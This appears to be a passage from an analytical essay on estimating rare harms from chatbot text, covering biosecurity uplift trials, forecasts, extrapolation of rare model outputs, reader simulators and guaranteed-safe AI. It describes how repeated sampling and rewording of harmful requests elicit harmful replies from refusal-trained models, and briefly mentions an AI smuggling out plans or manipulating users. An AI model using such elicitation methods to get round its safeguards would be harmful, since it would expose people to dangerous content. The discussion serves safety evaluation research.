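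The results date quickly. Four new leading models came out while the 2025 trial was running, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR also warns that such a trial covers one kind of threat, and may understate what AI can do because participants are still learning to use it. About 40 per cent never uploaded an image, for instance. Tests of trained people are rarer. In 2026 Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with its model than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable.

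Smaller studies can be falsely reassuring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which ten novices planned a project on paper with a new model called Beam and ten did so with Kimi K3, an existing model. The two groups' results did not differ significantly, and the report concludes that neither model offers novices material help. The data don't support this conclusion because the study had no group without AI. The results could have been the same even if both models had helped a great deal.

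### From ability to attempts

Everyone in these trials attempted the task because the researchers asked them to, and none of them wanted a weapon. The trials therefore estimate how likely a person is to succeed if they try. They provide no information about how many people would try, with or without AI.

Righetti's model makes the missing step explicit. It multiplies the number of people with a certain level of training by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would overcome the practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. The trials help estimate the share who could do the laboratory work, while the attempt rate comes from judgement and comparisons with other kinds of terrorism. Righetti puts the attempt rate at about 0.03 per million per year for people with a science degree, and assumes it would double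 if AI became a capable coach. If the rate were ten times lower, this group's contribution to the risk would also be ten times lower, and no trial of laboratory skill could show which rate was right.

The attempt rate would be hard to check directly. By the rule of three, showing that it is no higher than 0.03 in a million per year takes 100 million person-years without an attempt. Righetti assumes about 20 million people with science degrees, so investigators would have to watch all of them for five years and notice every attempt. Lone attackers were arrested an average of more than five years after they began preparing, so many attempts that began during the study would come to light only after it ended. The study would also measure only the base rate, and detecting the extra attempts due to a particular text would be harder still.

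### Asking experts instead

Because they lack frequencies, researchers have used forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that human action, deliberate or accidental, would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Righetti's estimate for epidemics caused by lone attackers rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent a year if AI becomes a capable coach. The range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 per cent.

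Individual forecasts vary more than the medians do. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey by the same institute. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the 77 respondents said 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter said 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. Groups also differ systematically. Williams shows in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that biosecurity experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts.

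Parry and colleagues also asked their respondents to predict the outcome of the 2025 laboratory trial before it was known, which gave a rare chance to check the accuracy of people who forecast this kind of risk.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Superforecasters | 8 per cent | 16 per cent |
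| Virologists | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Actual result | 6.6 per cent | 5.2 per cent |

Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The trial was small, so the true rate with internet only could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 15 per cent, which includes the median forecast of 12. With AI the range is about 1 to 13 per cent, and both the overall median forecast and the superforecasters' 16 per cent lie outside it. Most forecasters, then, expected AI to help novices far more than it did.

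The forecasters overestimated how well novices would use AI but underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. Most participants in the earlier survey thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The two errors push a risk estimate in opposite directions, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel.

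Almost no forecasts of actual attacks have reached the date when they could be checked. Righetti reports that experts in a survey published by the American senator Richard Lugar in 2005 put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. No attack on the scale they feared had happened by 2010, but insurgents in Iraq had used a toxic gas in several bombings, so whether the predicted attack happened depends on which attacks count. Even if none had happened, that would be little evidence against the forecast, because half of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance don't happen.

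Much smaller probabilities are harder to check against outcomes. The chance of no large human-caused epidemic in 25 years is 93 per cent if the true yearly risk is 0.3 per cent, and 78 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Twenty-five years without one would therefore hardly favour one estimate over the other, though they differ threefold.

The respondents treated evidence about ability as relevant to risk, but only loosely. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The median estimate was 0.7 per cent when respondents were asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. A simulator that reproduced these numbers would match expert opinion about how ability translates into attacks. That opinion may be the best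 guide available, but nobody has been able to compare it with actual attacks.

### What a simulator of weapon-building could be tested on

The next uplift trial would be a good test of a simulator's predictions about ability. A developer would give the simulator a general description of the participants and tasks, along with the kind of advice that the AI gives, and publish its forecast of the completion rate in each group before the trial ends. This could be compared with the forecasters' median prediction that 7 per cent of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat. A simulator that predicted everybody would follow good advice correctly would probably be wrong, as most of the experts were in 2025.

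Willingness is harder to test. A survey asking people whether they would like to build such a weapon would be limited by the false-positive floor. Requests to chatbots look more promising, because people make them privately and for their own reasons. A company could check whether a simulator correctly predicts which conversations lead to alarming technical questions. But students, journalists, novelists and safety testers also ask such questions, so a question alone doesn't show willingness.

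A rough calculation shows that such questions reveal little about attempts. Righetti assumes an attempt rate of about 0.01 in a million per year for people without a science degree. If that rate held for 800 million chatbot users, they would make about 8 attempts a year. If 1 user in 10,000 asked an alarming question each year, the company would see 80,000 people asking them, of whom at most 1 in 10,000 would be making an attempt. A simulator could predict all 80,000 questions correctly without identifying any of the 8 attempts.

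## How strong a guarantee could rest on such a simulator?

Nobody can directly observe a risk of a few in a million from a particular text, so a numerical guarantee has to rest on extrapolation from more common events. AI researchers have recently extrapolated the rare behaviour of language models with some success. Their methods work because they can ask a language model the same question as many times as they like.

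### Forecasting rare outputs from common ones

A developer might test a chatbot on 1,000 questions before users ask it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a way to forecast failures that such a test is too small to reveal. They measure each question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model answers a question safely 999 times in 1,000, the question's elicitation probability is 0.001, and a single reply would almost certainly not show the behaviour.

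The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of questions increases. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores rise by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in questions. The researchers therefore fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

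Suppose the worst 1 question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the worst 1 in 1,000 has 0.01. Their scores are −1.93 and −1.53, a rise of about 0.4. If the score rises by the same amount with each further tenfold increase in rarity, it reaches −0.72 for the worst 1 in 100,000, a probability of 0.13. A chatbot that gave no harmful replies in testing could therefore receive a question after release that elicits one about 1 time in 8.

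Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 per cent of the time.

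This is accurate enough to warn a developer of likely trouble. But a forecast that is too low a third of the time can't serve as an upper bound without a wide margin. The largest deployments in the experiments were only about a thousand times the size of the test. All the requests also came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask.

### Sampling from a less safe version

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by brute force is slow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B, responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but it responded harmfully to 74 per cent at least once when given 10,000 attempts at each request.

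Importance sampling reduces the work by drawing samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that complied more readily. They collected replies from that version and gave each one a weight:

weight = P(reply | original model) / P(reply | unsafe version)

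The estimated probability of harm is an average over all the replies, counting each harmful reply as its weight and each harmless one as zero. Suppose the original model responds harmfully 1 time in 10,000, so that 500 of its replies would probably include no harmful ones. If 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those 250, then each has a weight of 1/5,000 and the estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

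The results matched brute-force estimates while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The researchers need access to the model's weights to calculate both probabilities. The unsafe version must also be able to write every harmful reply the original could, because the estimate leaves out any it can't write. A second language model judges which replies are harmful, so its mistakes affect the estimate directly.

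Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by orders of magnitude. For a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the worst of 25 paraphrases raised the probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

### When the sampled thing is a reader

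A person can read a text for the first time only once, so each real reader supplies a single outcome. A researcher therefore can't measure a reader's probability of harm the way Jones and colleagues did for each question. The researcher could instead extrapolate across readers, using something measured on a scale.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 readers are distressed for more than 48 hours and 10 for more than 96. If the share falls tenfold with every additional 48 hours, 1 reader in a million will be distressed for more than ten days. If it falls tenfold each time the duration doubles, 48 in a million will be. Both curves fit the two observations exactly. At 72 hours they predict 32 and 26 readers, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. It would take around 100,000 readers to tell the curves apart, and the result would still be about distress rather than self-harm.

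Importance sampling fails because nobody knows the probability that a real person will respond in a given way, and that probability is the numerator of the weight. A developer could apply the method to simulated readers, whose probabilities are available, but the result would then depend on the simulator's own tail, which is the part in doubt. In the example where variance compression halved the spread of simulated distress, the method would only confirm the simulator's figure of one dangerous case in a billion, when the true figure was 1,350 in a million.

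Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to whole conversations, with a user simulator writing the user's messages. Their formula gives weights only to the chatbot's replies, because it treats the simulator as the true distribution of users. If simulated users are more patient than real ones, as in the customer service tests, the estimate will probably be too low, and more samples won't correct it.

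Researchers can do something similar with real people by recruiting a disproportionate number at high risk, which makes harmful responses common enough to count, as they were in SPOT. If high-risk people are 1 per cent of a chatbot's users but 50 per cent of a study's participants, each of them gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimate still leaves out any kind of vulnerable reader the study didn't recruit, such as people who never told a doctor about their thoughts.

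### Errors that multiply

Developers can try to estimate a text's risk by breaking the risk into steps. Suppose a text seriously distresses 1 per cent of its readers, 2 per cent of those readers develop suicidal thoughts as a result, and 1.5 per cent of that smaller group attempt suicide. The attributable risk of an attempt is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.015, or 3 in a million.

If each of the three figures could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the uncertainty in their product depends on whether the errors are correlated. Errors in a product add on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of three is ln 3, or about 1.10.

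- Independent errors partly cancel. Their combined size is √3 × 1.10 = 1.90, which is a factor of about 7. The risk could be anywhere from 0.4 to 20 in a million.
- Errors that run together add up fully, to 3 × 1.10 = 3.30, which is a factor of 27. The risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 81 in a million.

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 15. A single simulator's errors will probably be correlated, since a tendency to understate extreme responses would affect all three steps. Estimates from separate human studies are more likely to have independent errors, unless the studies share a weakness such as careless survey answers.

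A developer can also reduce misses by using two simulators that fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most 1 time in n, and the failures are independent, both fail at most 1 time in n². Two independent simulators that each miss 1 dangerous text in 100 would both miss only 1 in 10,000. But Mehri and colleagues found that most simulators resemble one another. If the second simulator misses a tenth of the texts that the first misses, 1 dangerous text in 1,000 gets past both.

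Errors accumulate over a conversation too. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a system provably meets its specification relative to that model, it will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 3 in a million over a 30-message conversation would then require ε to be about 1 in 10 million. This is a worst case because it treats every wrong prediction as harmful, and wrong predictions don't usually lead to harm. To relax the requirement, a developer would need to know how often they do.

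### When the prior decides the answer

When a study finds no harmful responses, the rule of three gives an upper bound, but any single best estimate also depends on a prior. One way to express a prior belief about a rate is as imaginary data, namely *a* harmful responses among *b* readers. If researchers then observe *k* harmful responses among *n* real readers, the updated estimate is

(a + k) / (b + n)

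Suppose an optimist starts by imagining 1 harmful response among a million readers, and a pessimist starts by imagining 1 among a thousand. The harmful response has a base rate close to zero, as attempts to build a weapon do, and none occurs.

| Real readers without harm | Optimist's estimate, per million | Pessimist's estimate, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 91 |
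| 1 million | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The estimate depends mostly on the prior as long as the imaginary readers outnumber the real ones. After 10,000 readers, the two estimates still differ ninetyfold, and the optimist's has hardly changed. If the optimist took the 1-in-a-million figure from a simulator, a study of 10,000 readers barely tested that simulator.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes a more cautious use of priors. It describes a committee whose members' theories all fit the available data, and one member is right. If nobody knows which one, the safe course is to act on the prediction of the member who predicts the most harm. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the method multiplies each theory's current probability by the risk it predicts, and adopts the risk predicted by the theory with the highest product.

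Suppose there are three theories about a text:

- It is nearly harmless (0.1 in a million), with probability 90 per cent.
- It is mildly harmful (3 in a million), with probability 9 per cent.
- It is very harmful (300 in a million), with probability 1 per cent.

The products are 0.09, 0.27 and 3, so the guardrail uses the third theory's risk of 300 in a million, although the average over the three theories is about 3 in a million. If 10,000 people then read the text without harm, the probability of the third theory falls to about 0.05 per cent and its product falls to 0.15. This is below the second theory's 0.27, so the guardrail switches to the second theory and its risk of 3 in a million.

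The proof assumes that the true theory had some prior probability, and its bound holds only with enough data. If the text harms people by discouraging them from seeking help, but every theory on the list covers only distress, then none of the theories is right and the bound could be too low. More computation won't fix this, either here or in the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose.

Worden argues that testing may never be enough for a sufficiently complicated device. His example is a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The prior probability that every entry is correct could be extremely small, so no finite number of correct answers would make anyone confident in the whole table. He is right if the guarantee must rule out every error, but a guarantee can allow some errors. If testers draw questions at random from those that users will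 ask, 3,000 correct answers are enough to show that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, whatever the prior. Worden's argument has more force when the questions change after the test, as they do when new kinds of users start using a chatbot.

### Cautious models and refused text

The guaranteed-safe proposal doesn't require an exact model. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This prediction is vague but can be correct, and it is enough if the danger starts at 60. Such a model is a conservative over-approximation, meaning it allows for everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and having the verifier check the specification against all of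 those behaviours.

This caution means refusing some harmless text. Suppose a developer will send only replies with an attributable risk below 3 in a million. For illustration, let the simulator's estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 0.01 in a million and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Suppose also that the estimates are right, but the developer can't know this and has to allow a margin.

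| Margin for error | Highest estimate allowed, per million | Replies refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.7 per cent |
| Factor of 7 | 0.4 | 5 per cent |
| Factor of 27 | 0.1 | 15 per cent |

With the widest margin, more than 95 per cent of the refused replies would have been within the limit. At the extreme, a model that treats any response by any reader as possible after any text is always sound but useless, because it would block everything.

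Ammann accepts a similar trade-off in biology. Her example is a rule barring any virus with a protein that could help it enter human cells, which would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. That may be worthwhile, because refusing a virus seldom endangers anyone. Refusing to answer a person in distress can do harm, so a cautious model has to allow for that too. If the upper bound on the risk is 20 in a million for the reply and 15 in a million for the refusal, neither meets the limit, but the developer still has to choose one. Dalrymple and colleagues see the same difficulty with self-driving cars, whose controllers nobody can safely switch off in traffic, and they call for a trustworthy backup system. For a reader in crisis, the backup might be a trained person.

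### Can anyone model readers well enough?

Critics doubt that the approach avoids the need for an accurate model. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that its advocates haven't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they still have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they asked directly what could go wrong and why. A commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the guaranteed-safe proposal was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible.

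This criticism is strong for human readers. A bound must be high enough to cover the worst plausible reader and low enough to let ordinary text through. With errors of 27-fold or more, few bounds on open-ended conversation would do both.

Defenders reply that the model only needs to be adequate for its purpose. In an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, one of them argued that the model has to predict only the variables that matter to the specification, within the range of outputs the AI may produce. A reader simulator could therefore be wrong about most of a reader's life and still be adequate. This lowers the requirement a lot, but the simulator must still predict the rare harmful response, which is the hardest variable to predict.

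Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They add that if an AI is powerful enough to carry out complicated plans against people, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is fair for deliberate manipulation, which an AI could hardly do reliably without predicting people well. It doesn't cover accidents, because a chatbot can lead 3 readers in a million to harm without being able to predict anything about them.

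#### Ranking instead of measuring

A developer whose simulator ranks texts correctly by risk but misjudges how large the risks are could still offer a relative guarantee, for example that no reply is riskier than a standard crisis message that millions of people have already read. That guarantee would require the simulator's errors to be similar for the reply and the standard message, which is doubtful if the two affect readers in different ways.

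Ranking drafts by their estimated risk becomes less reliable as the number of drafts grows. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts, each with a true risk of 3 in a million, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The lowest estimate will be about 0.09 in a million, because it belongs to the draft whose risk the simulator understates most. With 10 drafts, the lowest estimate will be about 0.6 in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when a system optimises for it. Limiting the number of drafts and checking the chosen one with a different method would reduce the error.

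#### Restricting the text

Developers can also limit what the AI may write, so that they have less to predict. Ammann describes a system that can return only a provably unique correct answer or nothing, which limits its influence to one bit of information per use. A commenter on her post proposed a similar limit as a sound over-approximation of human psychology, in which people are safe from any message shorter than N bits, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N.

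Counting bits makes sense against an AI that is trying to smuggle out a complicated plan or manipulate its users. It gives little protection to vulnerable readers, because a one-word answer can badly hurt someone who has asked whether they are a burden to their family.

An approved list of texts is more promising. A co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, also commenting on Ammann's post, described a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences approved by a safety board, so it needs no way to tell which sequences are dangerous. A chatbot could be limited to 20 replies written by clinicians whenever a user shows signs of suicidal planning. With 1.2 million such users a week, each reply would reach about 60,000 people in a week. That is roughly the number needed to detect a 10 per cent difference in recorded self-harm between two replies over 18 months, if the company assigned the replies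 at random and could link users to their records.

Researchers could then compare the replies with much less help from a simulator. However, people in crisis would get stock answers, which some may find dismissive. The list would not help users whose danger the chatbot fails to notice, and the chatbot's ordinary conversations would remain as hard to check as before.

### What would count against a simulator in use

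A developer who relies on a simulator should publish in advance which observations would show that it is wrong. At least four would be informative:

- Too many events. Suppose the simulator's predictions for a group of users, including their base rate, add up to 100 suicide attempts in a month, and health records show 130. Chance would produce such an excess less than 1 per cent of the time. Because records miss many cases, a count below 100 would be much weaker evidence in the simulator's favour.
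- Events in a group rated as safe. If the simulator gives a million readers an attributable risk of 1 in 10 million each, it predicts 0.1 cases. Three cases in which investigators have good evidence that the text was the cause would be very hard to explain as chance.
- A reversed ranking. If a company randomly assigns two replies and the one that the simulator ranks as safer leads to clearly more self-harm, the ranking is wrong for that kind of text.
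- Unstable predictions. If rewording the description of the same reader changes the predicted risk tenfold, at least one of the two predictions is badly wrong. A developer can check this without any human data, and the paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tried on language models suggest that it is worth checking.

Deaths and hospital visits take months to appear in records, but a chatbot receives the user's next message within minutes. If the simulator predicts that 1 per cent of users will express despair in their next message, and 150 out of 10,000 do, the developer can be confident within a day that the prediction is too low. Accurate predictions of next messages are weaker evidence that the simulator is reliable, since a person in the most danger may stop writing.

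Ammann recommends this kind of monitoring in general, with the system falling back to a more cautious policy when observations differ from the model's predictions. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is relative to a model and monitoring tests that model. Her critic in the comments thought monitoring an excellent idea, but went too far in calling it pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. Jones and colleagues also suggest using live data to track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and forecast how much longer a model can run at low risk.

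A developer can also update the bound after each month of use. Suppose the developer starts with a prior of 1 harmful response in a million readers and then observes 9 among 2 million. The new estimate is 10 in 3 million, or 3.3 in a million. Replies that the simulator had rated as within a limit of 3 in a million may now exceed it, so the guardrail has to become stricter.

If no cases occur, the number of readers can grow in steps. After n readers without harm, by the rule of three, we can't rule out about 3 cases among the next n. A developer willing to accept that uncertainty could double the number of readers at each step. Going from 1,000 readers to a billion would take 20 doublings, or 20 months with a month of follow-up for each, which is longer than many chatbot versions stay in use. A reader simulator has an advantage because people change more slowly than chatbots, so some of the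 evidence about how readers respond would carry over to the next version.

Monitoring is less likely to correct the simulator's errors when they block harmless text. Users never see the blocked replies, so no outcome contradicts the prediction, and a developer who retrains the simulator on live data learns only about the replies that it let through. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that errors in a world model can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when developers update the model. To find wrongly blocked replies, the developer could release a small random sample of those just above the limit, provided that clinicians who read them first expect no harm.
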